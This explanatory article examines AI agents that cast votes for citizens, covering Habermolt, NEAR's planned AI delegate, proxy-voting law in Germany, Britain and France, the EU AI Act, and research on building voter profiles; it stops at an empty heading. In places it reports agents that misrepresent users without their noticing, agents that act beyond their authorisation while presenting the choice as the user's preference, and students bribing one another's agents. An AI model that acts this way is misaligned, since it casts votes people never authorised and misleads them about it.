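# AI Voting Representatives: Training Data, Whose Preferences Count, and Citizens' Control and Accountability

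## What AI voting representatives are and where they have been tried

An AI voting representative is a software agent that uses a stored record of one person's views to decide how to vote and to cast the vote on that person's behalf. The person may be a voter in a referendum, a shareholder or a member of an online organisation; "citizen" here refers to any of them. The agent runs on a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It gives the model the text of a proposal and the citizen's record, the model returns a yes, a no or a ranking of the options, and the agent submits that answer as the citizen's ballot.

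People who favour AI voting representatives usually start from citizens' lack of time. Liat Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) argues that direct democracy fails in large societies because nobody can form an opinion on every bill, or even find the time to vote on each one. An AI agent can at least process the text. In Lavi's model, every citizen owns an agent built to reflect their opinions, ethical intuitions and preferences about allocating resources, and the agents together vote on all legislation. The owner decides how much freedom to give the agent and when to step in.

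### Advisers, simulations and AI politicians

Voting-advice websites already ask citizens a few questions and suggest how to vote, but they don't cast the vote. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an essay that Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders drew from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a personal assistant that would give better advice, covering candidates, donations and ballot measures. Schneier and Sanders treat letting the assistant cast the vote as a separate and far more speculative step. The separation makes sense because a citizen can ignore a bad recommendation, whereas a bad vote cast by a representative has already been counted. In practice the difference may be small, since some citizens will approve whatever the assistant suggests, and Schneier and Sanders imagine an assistant that doesn't ask when the citizen's past behaviour makes their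 position clear.

Simulations of public opinion use similar technology to predict how people will behave. Their builders feed a language model data about a person or a population to make a "digital twin". Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, name Artificial Societies, Simile and Aaru as companies that do this. They object that the person being modelled has no further say in the twin, even when it is wrong or the person has changed their mind. A pollster can also accept errors that cancel out in the total, but when two AI representatives make opposite errors, two people's votes have still gone to the wrong side.

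Owning an agent does not guarantee that it represents its owner's views either. On Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch, every agent has a human owner, but Low and Duys point out that nothing ensures its posts reflect what that person thinks.

An AI politician is one system that acts for everybody. In a July 2025 conference talk, *H-AI-L to the Chief*, Lane Rettig (2025) announced work on an "AI President" that would govern the blockchain network NEAR so that its human members could attend to other things. A member can correct a personal agent they disagree with, which changes one vote, but a member who disagrees with an AI president is in the same position as a citizen who disagrees with any president.

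### The path of a delegated vote

Several parties are involved in the vote between the citizen's permission and the final tally. The provider is the company or body that builds and runs the agent. A separate developer often makes the underlying language model (the base model), training it on general text before the agent holds any information about the citizen.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
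|---|---|---|
| Permission | The citizen gives the agent a mandate: which subjects, for how long, and with what power to act alone | The citizen, within the law and the settings the provider offers |
| Profile | Interviews, questionnaires or imported data become a stored record of views | The citizen supplies the answers; the provider designs the questions and the rules for what to keep |
| Base model | A general language model reads the profile and the proposal | The developer trains it; the provider selects it and can replace it |
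| Decision | The agent produces a vote, or asks the citizen first | Mostly the provider, through its instructions to the model; the citizen, if asked |
| Count | The ballots go into a total under some voting rule | Whoever runs the election, company meeting or platform |
| Review | The citizen inspects the vote, corrects the profile or withdraws the mandate | The citizen, with whatever tools the provider has built |

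Citizens have the most control at the start and end of this process and the least in the middle, where the vote is decided. Suppose a profile contains a long interview about taxes and schools, but the vote is about fishing quotas. The base model will still produce an answer if the software prompts it for one. That answer may draw on what the citizen said about taxes, or it may be the one the model would have given without a profile, and an outside observer can't tell which. An agent can avoid this problem by abstaining or asking the citizen when the profile has too little relevant information, but it then saves the citizen less time.

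In a public election, the election authority would run the count and would have to recognise the agent's right to cast the ballot. A private platform can decide for itself which agents may vote. It may also run both the agents and the count, in which case citizens have to trust a single body with no independent check.

### Where the proposal came from

César Hidalgo, a physicist who works on collective behaviour and economic development, brought the idea to a wide audience in a 2018 TED talk, calling it "augmented democracy". He proposed that each citizen should have a software agent, trained on that citizen's own data, that would vote directly on legislation, bypassing elected politicians. Lavi credits the 2018 proposal to Jairo Gudiño, who later wrote about it with Hidalgo. At the time, it was a thought experiment. Software could then predict choices from a person's past data, but it could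 not usefully discuss politics or read an unfamiliar bill.

Language models changed that, and in 2024 Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo published a study of them as agents for augmented democracy. According to passages Lavi quotes, each agent was based on only a short list of demographic characteristics and some choices between pairs of policies. In the same passages, the researchers reject AI politicians, meaning a single system built to listen to everyone, in favor of many agents, each controlled by its own human. Lavi objects that the 2024 version had moved from actual representation towards simulation. In her own paper, she returns to representation and asks that agents be given the vote itself.

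*One Person, One Bot* is closer to a manifesto than to a design. Lavi's proposal depends on someone first fixing the errors, biases and security holes of language models, and she focuses on the problems that would remain. She worries that the public could be manipulated, and wants a constitution that is hard to change, with separate procedures for laws of different rank. Privacy concerns her less, because she thinks people have grown used to sharing their politics publicly. Her most serious worry is that somebody with central authority would have to set the system up and then hand that authority over, which few people in history have been willing to do. She responds with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that a model nobody develops will never be used, so even a slim chance of success justifies the work. This is a reason to do research, but it gives no estimate of whether the system would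 work, and Lavi does not claim that it does.

Schneier and Sanders develop the idea more gradually. They argue in AI Frontiers that too little information passes from voters to politicians through a choice between candidates every few years, a handful of yes-or-no ballot measures, and some polls. An agent that could answer on a citizen's behalf would let governments ask many more questions, offer more options than yes or no, and ask between elections. At their most ambitious, they imagine a legislature in which millions of personal agents debate and vote, consulting their owners on the issues those owners care about most. To build trust, they suggest that the agent guess the citizen's answer to a new question, check the guess, and use the result to adjust how often it needs to ask. They expect agents to be used first in non-governmental votes, and mention proposals for AI proxies in shareholder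 voting. They acknowledge that all this involves many "ifs" and "coulds."

### Habermolt

Habermolt, a website that Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built during a research fellowship in 2026, is the closest thing to a working AI voting representative that the public can use. Users open a question for deliberation instead of voting on bills, and their agents try to settle on one statement that the group can share. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in enough detail to follow a single user through it.

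The agent first interviews the user and records what it learns in a "memory", a free-text profile that it uses across deliberations. The user then sets a "heartbeat", which determines how often the agent looks for new deliberations. At each heartbeat, the agent reviews the open questions and joins those for which it rates its memory of the user as sufficient. It writes a short opinion in the user's name and can add a statement if an important position seems to be missing from the existing ones. It then ranks all the candidate statements, and the platform picks a winner using the Schulze method, a voting rule for ranked ballots. Once the heartbeat is set, the user doesn't need to be present or even know that a deliberation exists. A user who wants more control can send the agent to a particular question, and the agent first interviews them on that topic.

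The result becomes final only if the person who opened the deliberation closes it. When a new statement arrives, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, where later heartbeats can move it up or down, and recomputes the winner. Users can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement their agent wrote, and each edit triggers a recount. Because people who were absent have no particular reason to return, the platform also emails them once a week. A language model scores the agent's unreviewed actions for the risk that they misrepresent the user, and the email starts with the riskiest one and a link to the page where the user can correct it.

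The platform's own agents run on a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Users can also connect an agent they run themselves, which can use a different model and store their views in a different way. In their May 2026 report, Low and colleagues counted 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 opinions per agent and 17 per deliberation.

These numbers are small, and so are the stakes. The rankings are counted as ballots under a voting rule, so Habermolt meets the definition of an AI voting representative. But a winning statement has no legal force, and Low and Duys concede that one person could send in several agents. They also suspect that people do not check their agents when the outcome changes nothing. If so, behaviour on the site is an uncertain guide to what people would do with a vote that mattered.

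### NEAR's delegates

Votes with money at stake were supposed to come next, at NEAR. Its governance body, House of Stake, is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an online body whose members vote on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), usually in proportion to the tokens they hold. Members lock up NEAR tokens to get voting power, which they may delegate to someone else. Blockworks' *NEAR Protocol Token Transparency Filing* dates House of Stake's first alpha launch to 7 August 2025.

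The plan for AI delegates predates the launch. In *Transitions*, a post explaining his move to the NEAR Foundation as head of research, Rettig promised both an assistant for human delegates and an AI delegate that would take part in governance directly. In its launch announcement, House of Stake planned autonomous delegates trained on users' values for the last of three phases. The NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* then set dates: a dashboard for evaluating proposals in the last quarter of 2025, a "Delegate Agent" in the first quarter of 2026, and an agent to manage committee membership in the second quarter.

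Even if released on schedule, the Delegate Agent would not at first have represented any particular member. The design called for a single delegate that would vote based on the dashboard's evaluations, whose first criteria were whether a proposal was clear, complete and in line with NEAR's mission and priorities. It listed copies personalised with a member's own private record only as a possible upgrade. The first release would have been closer to Rettig's AI president than to Lavi's one bot per person. One person who replied on NEAR's forum thought it was too early to give an agent much voting power and suggested a cap on how much members could delegate to it.

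The dashboard reached an alpha release, but there is no public sign that the delegate followed. In *Farewell and Thanks*, Rettig, signing as Lane, told the forum that he had left the Foundation after about a year. The NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* for 2026 covers analytics, the experience of delegates and the on-chain execution of decisions, but includes no AI delegate in any quarter. House of Stake's plans for April to December 2026 discuss only ordinary delegates, and it paused the formal role it had created for them. Only 139 of the 425 addresses that had locked tokens had delegated to another address. When members approved a cut in token issuance in November 2026, The Block's *NEAR governance approves proposal to cut token issuance ceiling to 1.6%* (2026) reported an ordinary vote of token holders.

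Two thirds of the members who took the trouble to obtain a vote did not delegate it, so demand for voting agents may be lower than some expect. However, these members were already engaged, and the case for agents depends on people who are less so.

Agents have also voted in a classroom at Stanford's business school, where thirty undergraduates have taken part in weekly governance experiments. *Training AI To Govern For Us*, from Poets&Quants for Execs, calls one of these experiments an "agentic legislature". Some students in it tried to bribe one another's agents. As of December 2026, there was no public record of any national or local election counting a vote cast by a citizen's agent.

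### Authorisation and accountability

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) examined two formal tests of whether someone is a representative, which Suzanne Dovi sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on political representation. The first is authorisation, which requires that the people represented gave this person the right to act for them, through an election or another accepted procedure. The second is accountability, which requires that those people can make the representative answer for what he or she did, traditionally by voting the representative out. Pitkin thought both tests incomplete because they leave out how a representative should act between being authorised and being held to account.

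A personal agent could do better than a member of parliament on authorisation, because it acts for only one person, who either gave permission or did not. A member of parliament also acts for people who voted for somebody else. Accurate prediction is no substitute for permission. A company that could predict a woman's vote perfectly from her browsing history would have no more right to cast it than her husband has, however well he knows her. Low and Duys accept a version of this point, writing that learning what people prefer is a long way from holding a mandate to act for them. It is harder to say how specific the permission must be. A Habermolt user who sets a heartbeat has agreed to be represented in deliberations that nobody has opened yet, on subjects the user may never have considered.

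Accountability is harder to achieve. Politicians who ignore voters may lose an office they want to keep. A citizen can correct an agent or switch it off, which protects the next vote, but the agent has no office to lose and no reason to fear being switched off. The threat of a penalty can make someone more careful only if the penalty falls on the people who built the agent or chose its model, but the citizen gave the vote to the agent rather than to them.

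## Whether a citizen may hand a vote to software

In Germany, a citizen cannot authorise another person or software to vote for them in a federal election. Section 14 of the *Federal Elections Act* (1993) allows each person to vote only once, requires them to do so "personally" and rules out proxies. The same rule applies to European elections. Before the 2014 European election, the Federal Returning Officer warned in *Voting right may be exercised only once* (2014) that anyone who votes without being entitled to do so commits an offence under section 107a of the Penal Code.

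Germans must vote personally, but they can do so by post. The exception for people who need help shows that the rule is about who makes the decision. Voters who cannot read, or whose disability prevents them from casting a vote, may bring a helper, but the helper may only communicate a decision that the voter has already made and expressed. The Act forbids help that replaces or alters the voter's own decision, and help from anyone with a conflict of interest. In 2019, the German parliament added a sentence to section 107a stating that a helper who casts a vote without an expressed decision from the voter is voting without authority.

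The principle behind this exception would cover a device that marks the ballot as a blind voter dictates, but not an AI voting representative, whose purpose is to work out a decision the citizen hasn't made. An essay in The Fulcrum presents the opposite case through an imaginary American lawsuit, in which a candidate objects to a vote that a citizen's AI cast without the citizen's active involvement. The AI's developers reply that the agent is indistinguishable from its owner, so using it is more like googling how to vote than like delegating. But someone who googles how to vote still has to mark the ballot.

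German law therefore allows a citizen to ask an agent how to vote and then fill in the ballot paper accordingly. When elections are held every four years, the ban takes up very little of that citizen's time. It would matter much more under Lavi's proposal, in which citizens vote on all legislation, but a country would need new laws to create those votes anyway, and those laws could allow agents to cast them.

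Changing the rule for existing elections might require more than amending section 14. Some German politicians have proposed letting parents vote on behalf of their children, and the political scientist Strohmeier argues that this would violate the constitution. Parents already act for their children in most legal matters, so the case for letting a software company's product vote for someone might seem even weaker. But an adult can choose an agent, which a small child cannot do.

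### Human proxies in Britain and France

Great Britain and France both allow one person to cast another's vote. British voters have to give a reason, such as travel, work or disability, but French voters no longer do. Both countries set stricter conditions for the proxy than for the voter, and legislators wrote all of those conditions assuming the proxy would be a person.

| Condition | Great Britain | France | Would an AI agent meet it? |
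|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | A person eligible to vote in the same election | A registered voter who holds full electoral rights | No, because software has no electoral rights |
| For how many people | Four, of whom at most two may be voters other than overseas and armed forces voters | Two, of whom at most one may have arranged the proxy in France | Only if the law treats every copy as a separate proxy |
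| On what proof | The voter applies with identity details, and the proxy shows photo ID at the polling station | The voter proves their identity to the police, a court, a consulate or a certified digital service, and the proxy shows ID when voting | In part: the citizen can prove who they are, but the agent has no document to show |
| Withdrawal | The voter can cancel, or vote in person before the proxy does | The same | Yes, if the provider stops the agent in time |

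A legislature could drop the identity document requirement or accept a digital certificate instead. The limit on how many proxy votes one person may hold is harder to adapt. It is meant to stop one person from collecting other people's votes, which a provider with a hundred thousand customers would be doing on a large scale. If the law counted each customer's agent separately, the provider would comply with the limit, but one change to the base model could still change all those votes at once.

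Human proxies don't set an especially high standard of faithfulness, because the secret ballot prevents a British or French voter from checking whether the proxy followed instructions. A software agent could at least keep a record of what it did, although that record would create problems for ballot secrecy. The law allows human proxies despite the risk partly because an unfaithful one can misuse only a few votes.

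A voter in either country could also appoint a friend as proxy and ask the friend to vote as the AI agent recommends. This appears to be lawful, since neither country regulates how a proxy reaches a decision, but it requires one willing friend for every few voters.

### What international standards require

Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs "directly or through freely chosen representatives". It also requires elections with universal and equal suffrage and a secret ballot, which guarantee the free expression of the voters' will. The article does not require voters to appear in person. Britain and France are parties to the Covenant.

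The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interpreted the article in its General Comment 25 of 1996 to mean that voters should be able to form their opinions independently, without compulsion or manipulative interference, and that help for blind, disabled or illiterate voters should be independent. The comment is not itself binding and predates the technology by decades, but it suggests that a state allowing agents to vote would have to show that the ballots expressed the citizens' will and that the provider had not steered them. It would be hard to show that ballots expressed the citizens' will if the agent fell back on its base model's default position whenever a citizen's profile didn't cover an issue.

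The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, published its Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters in 2002. The code accepts proxy voting only under very strict rules and limits how many proxies a single voter may hold. This wording implies that the proxy is a voter too. The code also requires voting to be individual and prohibits any control by one voter over another's vote. A country could depart from these guidelines, but if it admitted AI agents, it would depart from both the numerical limit and the assumption that a proxy is a voter.

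### Votes that ballot law doesn't govern

An advisory vote avoids most of these rules. A city council can ask residents' agents about a new bus route and remain free to ignore the answer. Habermolt's deliberations are advisory in this sense.

Advice can still influence decisions. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that even a simulation everyone regards as provisional can gain authority once it enters the policy record, where later decisions treat it as a baseline. A poll of agents could gain authority the same way. Low and colleagues warn that agents that misrepresent their users, possibly without the users noticing, could distort the outcome while making participation appear broad.

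Private bodies have more freedom, because they can write their own voting rules. The Archdiocese of Vienna, for example, has allowed parents to cast their children's votes in parish council elections since 1970. In companies, the EU's Shareholder Rights Directive lets shareholders appoint any person or company with legal capacity as a proxy to vote for them. Software has no legal capacity, but the firm that runs it does, so the firm could hold the proxy and let each shareholder's agent decide. The directive also requires the proxy holder to follow the shareholder's instructions, and it is an open question whether "vote as my agent decides" counts as such an instruction.

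Many investors have no vote to hand over, because they hold shares through mutual funds and the fund is the legal shareholder. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) begins with these investors, whose fund managers vote on their behalf with limited insight into what they want. An investor's AI agent would have a say only if the manager agreed to give it one.

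Asset managers may adopt AI without giving each client an agent that votes according to that client's views. According to Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, JPMorgan is reportedly replacing human proxy advisers with an AI system called Proxy IQ to vote $7 trillion in client assets. The bank has released few details. If the system applies one set of criteria to all clients' shares, it is more like NEAR's planned delegate than a personal agent.

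### Direct Democracy Cyprus

A political party can bring its members' votes into parliament without any change to ballot law by promising that its legislators will vote as the members decide. Direct Democracy Cyprus, founded by Fidias Panayiotou, a YouTuber and member of the European Parliament, made such a promise. Its app, Agorà, lets verified citizens indicate how they want the party's representatives to vote. Citizens do this themselves, but if the party allowed it, a software agent could vote in the app on a citizen's behalf. The vote in parliament would still be cast by a human legislator, whose right to vote there is undisputed.

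The party first used Agorà to choose its 56 parliamentary candidates. Its announcement, published in Tothemaonline's *Άμεση Δημοκρατία*, invited citizens to select them between 12 and 14 March 2026, and more than 16,000 took part. In the May election, the party won 5.4% of the vote and four of the 56 seats. The new House had to elect its president almost immediately, and the party's four members voted without consulting the app. Cyprus Mail's *Fidias supporters displeased as app bypassed for House president vote* (2026) reported on a video in which two party members, Ioannis Damianou and Nikos Loukas, complained that the leadership had disregarded its supporters.

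Panayiotou had defended the decision beforehand in a video, which the newspaper Politis summarised in *Γιατί δεν τέθηκε στο app της Άμεσης Δημοκρατίας το ερώτημα για Προεδρία*. His technical reason was that the developers had needed about three months to prepare the app for the earlier votes. His political reason was that announcing the group's choice in advance could affect the balance between the parties, so nobody should know it until the last moment. The group would instead talk to all the other parties and then decide collectively. A Philenews opinion column, *Έχει και η κοροϊδία τα όριά της* ("Even mockery has its limits"), replied that the party had promised to let the public decide and to be transparent, but was telling nobody about those meetings. The four members later apologised on the party's podcast.

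AI agents would not have solved the technical problem, because the delay was in building the software rather than in getting people to use it. They might have helped with secrecy, because agents can answer within minutes. The party could have run the count just before the parliamentary vote and kept the result from its rivals, but its members would then have had to trust the leadership to report it accurately. Even with both problems solved, members could not have bargained. Schneier and Sanders note in AI Frontiers that elected legislators can negotiate, compromise, refine a bill and call another vote, and that a single yes-or-no vote by the public does not allow any of this.

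Many constitutions also prevent such a promise from being binding. Article 38 of Germany's Basic Law frees members of parliament from orders and instructions and makes them answerable only to their conscience. Article 27 of the French constitution voids any binding mandate and makes a legislator's right to vote personal. EU law applies the same principle to the European Parliament, so Panayiotou cannot accept a binding mandate there from an app or anyone else, though he can choose to follow the app every time.

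A party can still refuse to renominate a legislator who ignores its members, but it can't ask a court to enforce their vote. This is a serious weakness for citizens who want their agents to decide. It is also a safeguard, because a legislator who suspects that someone has tampered with the agents can disregard them.

### The AI Act's entry on elections

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and Annex III lists the uses in this class. Point 8 includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as software for campaign logistics.

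This wording clearly covers an assistant that recommends a candidate, but it is less certain that it covers an agent that votes. An agent that casts a ballot affects the outcome by one vote, and a provider that runs many agents affects it by more. But according to the Act's recitals, the entry protects the right to vote from undue outside interference, and a provider could argue that an agent acting for its owner is not an outsider. The provider could also claim the exemption if the agent sent its ballot straight to the count without showing it to anyone. A court would have good reason to reject that reading, because the citizen would lose the Act's protection by seeing less of what the agent does.

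The Act also exempts some listed systems from the high-risk class if they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but this exemption probably doesn't cover AI voting representatives. It never applies to systems that profile people, and a voting representative needs a profile of its owner's politics. Data protection law restricts such profiles too.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The relevant Annex III entry covers only elections and referendums, and its recital refers to the public right to vote. It therefore appears to exclude shareholder meetings and DAO votes, where agents face the fewest legal obstacles. Election law still determines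 whether an agent may cast a ballot, and complying with the Act does not give it that right.

### Predicting a vote and having permission to cast it

Research on voting agents has focused on how well they predict people's preferences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on digital twins of citizens and lawmakers, tests whether agents can infer a person's preferences on policy proposals the person has not directly evaluated. Even an agent that did this perfectly would predict only what a citizen would answer if asked. She may want to abstain, wait until a friend has explained the proposal, or boycott a vote she considers unfair. She can also withdraw her permission without giving a reason, even if the agent still predicts her answers accurately.

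Luo, Arora and Guirado argue that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. They distinguish participants, who shape the process, from subjects, whom others observe and model, and they don't think it is enough to ask people to review the results afterwards. They also want an identified person or organization to answer for every consequential choice, validation that is not controlled by whoever commissioned the simulation, and a formal way for affected people to contest the result. Their paper concerns simulations that inform policy and does not discuss casting votes. But casting a vote in someone's name goes further than informing a policymaker about them, so it is hard to see why the conditions should be weaker.

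They also worry that simulations turn political questions into technical ones and move authority towards the people who build the models. With voting agents, this would happen if a provider treated a certain accuracy score as enough reason to cast votes.

Schneier and Sanders's proxy need not consult its owner when her past behaviour makes her position clear. A defender of this design could reasonably argue that the citizen can give permission in advance, by telling the agent to vote alone in clear cases and to ask in the rest. That is real permission, but it works only if the agent can tell which cases are clear. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the frontier models it tested systematically fail to distinguish situations in which a user's stated preferences settle what to do from those in which they don't. An agent built on such a model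 may act without authorisation while presenting its action as the user's preference. A more accurate model would make this mistake less harmful, but even a correct guess in an unclear case would fall outside the citizen's permission, which covers only clear cases.

A group may also try to give permission on behalf of its members, for instance if a DAO voted to assign every member an agent unless they opted out. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) develops a formal theory of collective consent, in which a society decides which options to permit by combining its members' views. It assumes that such consent is legitimate to the extent that it represents and respects the input of the people affected. The DAO could meet that standard if its members voted on the rule themselves, but it could not use the newly assigned agents' votes as evidence that members approved of having them.

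## How a citizen's views are put into the agent

Once a citizen permits an agent to vote, the agent needs a profile of that citizen. The simplest kind lists demographic facts such as age, race and party, but it reveals little about any one person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 answer questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes, as 1,052 real adults would. Given only demographics, the model matched the person's actual answer 60.4% of the time. Predicting each question's most common answer in the sample for everyone would have matched 59.3% of the time.

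A useful profile therefore has to contain something the citizen said or did. The possible sources differ in who chooses the material and how easily the citizen can check it.

| Source | Who selects the material | What it misses | Can the citizen read and correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Whoever writes the questions | The citizen's reasons, and any subject without a question | Yes, answer by answer |
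| Choices between pairs of policies | Whoever draws up the list of policies | Reasons, strength of feeling, and policies not on the list | The choices, but not what the model infers from them |
| Interview | The interviewer, by asking, and the citizen, by answering | Subjects that never come up | Yes, if the provider shows the transcript or notes |
| Written instructions | The citizen | Anything the citizen forgets or can't put into words | Yes |
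| Messages, reading and other traces | The citizen's habits, and the companies that record them | Views the citizen never expressed, and the reason for reading something | Only if the provider turns the traces into readable text |

### Surveys and interviews

Participants in Park and colleagues' study each spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer, which asked set questions about their lives and their views on society and made up follow-up questions as they answered. They also completed several surveys. The model scored 69.4% at predicting a participant's survey answers from the interview transcript, 69.3% from the person's other survey answers and 72.8% from both. When participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so using both sources closed about two thirds of the gap between the model's score with demographics alone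 and people's own consistency.

Interviews did better on work, religion, class and well-being, and surveys did better on the sections about attitudes. Most votes are about attitudes, which seems to favour surveys. But that advantage may not carry over to real votes, because the survey profile came largely from the same questionnaire as the test (the researchers removed the tested questions), and a citizen's agent will have to vote on bills that no questionnaire anticipated. Interviews may be more useful for those bills, because people bring up things nobody thought to ask about.

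The transcripts contained the answer to only about one test question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. One participant, for example, mentioned being enrolled in school, from which the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work. That is a safe inference about someone's circumstances, but inferring a student's view of tuition fees in the same way would be closer to stereotyping, even though the answer might often be right.

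### Choices and written instructions

Letting citizens describe their own views may be the simplest method. Park and colleagues also had participants write a short paragraph about themselves, and the model scored 59.7% with it, no better than with demographics. The paragraph covered background and personality, so it was not a fair test of political instructions, but other evidence also suggests that people find it hard to describe their own views.

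Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Among the 267 people analyzed, an agent given a person's choices matched 74% of their later decisions, and an agent given their instructions matched 71%. An agent given only two past choices did as well as one given the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions, the agent did about as well as the one given the choices, so the problem was mainly that people struggled to write good instructions.

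When people had to pick one of the agents, the share who picked the more accurate one was also not significantly above half. A provider that lets citizens choose between a questionnaire and a text box therefore can't assume they will choose the one that produces the more accurate agent. It could withhold a few of each citizen's answers from both versions of the agent and check which version predicts those answers better.

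Lotteries, however, are much simpler than policies. Because they differ only in amounts and probabilities, a couple of choices can reveal a lot about someone's attitude to risk, while two choices about schools reveal very little about a citizen's views on fishing quotas. The list of options also limits what a citizen can express. In the Brazilian experiment in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, volunteers chose between random pairs from 67 policies, all taken from the programmes of two presidential candidates, so they could not express support for a policy that neither candidate had proposed.

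A profile can contain both choices and written instructions. Ellis and Huang found that when the two conflicted, Claude was more likely than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. A citizen who supplies both may therefore get a different vote if the provider changes the base model.

### Messages, reading and other traces

Traces are attractive for an agent meant to save time because they take no effort from the citizen. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a system that infers written profiles from behavioural data and has agents answer surveys from them. The paper compares the agents' answers with the spread of answers in a demographic group, such as people aged 30 to 49. This comparison may be good enough for a pollster, but it does not show that any one profile represents the person it came from.

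Inferring views from what people read and write is also likely to produce mistakes about individual citizens. People read columnists they disagree with, and write differently to their boss than to their friends. What someone reads on a social network depends partly on what the platform shows them, so a profile built from it may record the platform's choices as the citizen's. The provider could show the citizen the inferred profile and ask for corrections, but checking it carefully might take as long as answering a questionnaire.

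### How much the agent needs

Fulay and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time shareholders spend teaching an agent and how faithfully it represents them. They recommend collecting each shareholder's general background and views on particular policies, with open-ended questions to learn the reasons for those views. They also recommend updating the shareholder's profile as views change or important meetings approach.

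Shortening the interview may reduce accuracy only a little. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three quarters of the improvement over agents built from demographics. An actual 24-minute interview might do worse, because a random fifth of a long conversation still touches on most of its subjects. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary reduced accuracy to 68.7%.

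Replacing a person's full record with a summary can make predictions less accurate. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that this happened with Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which 2,058 people each answered 500 questions. The paper suggests that a profile's organisation matters as well as its length, and studies a format with separate parts for who the person is, how they approach choices, and what they value.

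Low and colleagues found that Habermolt agents with longer profiles wrote opinions slightly more like those of other agents in the same deliberation, with a correlation of 0.15. Users with long profiles may have been more alike to begin with, but the length of a profile is a poor guide to how well it represents someone.

Even with detailed data about each person, agents have trouble telling people apart. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that such data significantly improved predictions about individuals. But the simulations captured differences between people on the same question only weakly, with a correlation about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

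### Instructions or further training

A provider can put the profile in the model's instructions or train the model further on it, which is called fine-tuning. Fulay and colleagues describe the difference using a function that takes a shareholder's preferences and a proposal and returns the probability that the shareholder would vote yes. When the preferences are in the instructions, everyone shares one function and only the preferences given to it differ, whereas fine-tuning on a person's data changes the function itself.

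The instructions given to the model can be simple. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) includes the ones it used to predict consumers' answers. They tell the model that it is the digital twin of a specific human and that it should treat the person's data "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". The profile follows the instructions, and its fullest version puts summaries before the person's own words and multiple-choice answers. A political agent could use the same layout.

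With this method, the citizen can read exactly what the agent receives, and a correction takes effect at the next vote. The provider can also move the profile to a newer model. Free Systems describes one such profile, an overview of its author's political philosophy for corporate governance, which he developed with Claude for his own delegate. The method's weakness is that the agent's votes can depend on phrasing the citizen may have chosen without meaning much by it. Free Systems also reports a separate test in which an agent was instructed to imitate ISS, a firm that advises investors how to vote. Small changes of emphasis in the instructions, such as "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed how often the agent agreed with ISS.

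Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, tried the other method, training a separate model for each person. Their subjects included 18 Swiss parliamentary candidates, and for each one they used 48 survey answers for training and 12 for testing. The survey gave no reasons for the answers, so the researchers first trained each model on arguments that a larger model had written for both sides. The model then answered each question several times, writing a short rationale before each answer, and a reward favoured attempts that matched the candidate's real answer in the required format.

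For the Swiss candidates, this worked better than putting the answers in the prompt. The largest model's score rose from 66.2 to 70.7, on a measure that weights each possible answer equally and on which guessing scores 50. The researchers also tested 21 American survey respondents, who could answer yes, no or neutral. With the answers in the prompt, all three models scored below the guessing level of 33.3, and the best trained model reached only 45.4. The models were small by current standards, so training may have less of an advantage over prompting with a stronger model.

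Training on individuals also has practical disadvantages. Berdoz and colleagues considered it too expensive to do for a representative sample of voters, and Fulay and colleagues warn that a model trained only on environmental and social proposals might do badly on other subjects. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that even models fine-tuned on many people's responses need carefully prepared data and their own computing budget.

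It also leaves the citizen with no profile to read, because their views exist only as changes to the model's parameters. The reasons the model gives for its answers are a poor substitute. Before training, one model disagreed with the statement that unequal chances in life are not really a big problem. After training on a right-leaning American's survey answers, it agreed, on the grounds that some inequality provides incentives. The respondent may or may not have believed this, since the survey didn't collect reasons.

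Park and colleagues combined the two methods, fine-tuning one model on many participants and still giving it each person's interview and survey answers. This raised the model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, reached 72.8% with instructions alone. But the fine-tuning data included other participants' answers to the test questions. A provider would not have such answers for a new bill unless many citizens had already voted on it, so for now instructions look more practical.

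### The Stanford class

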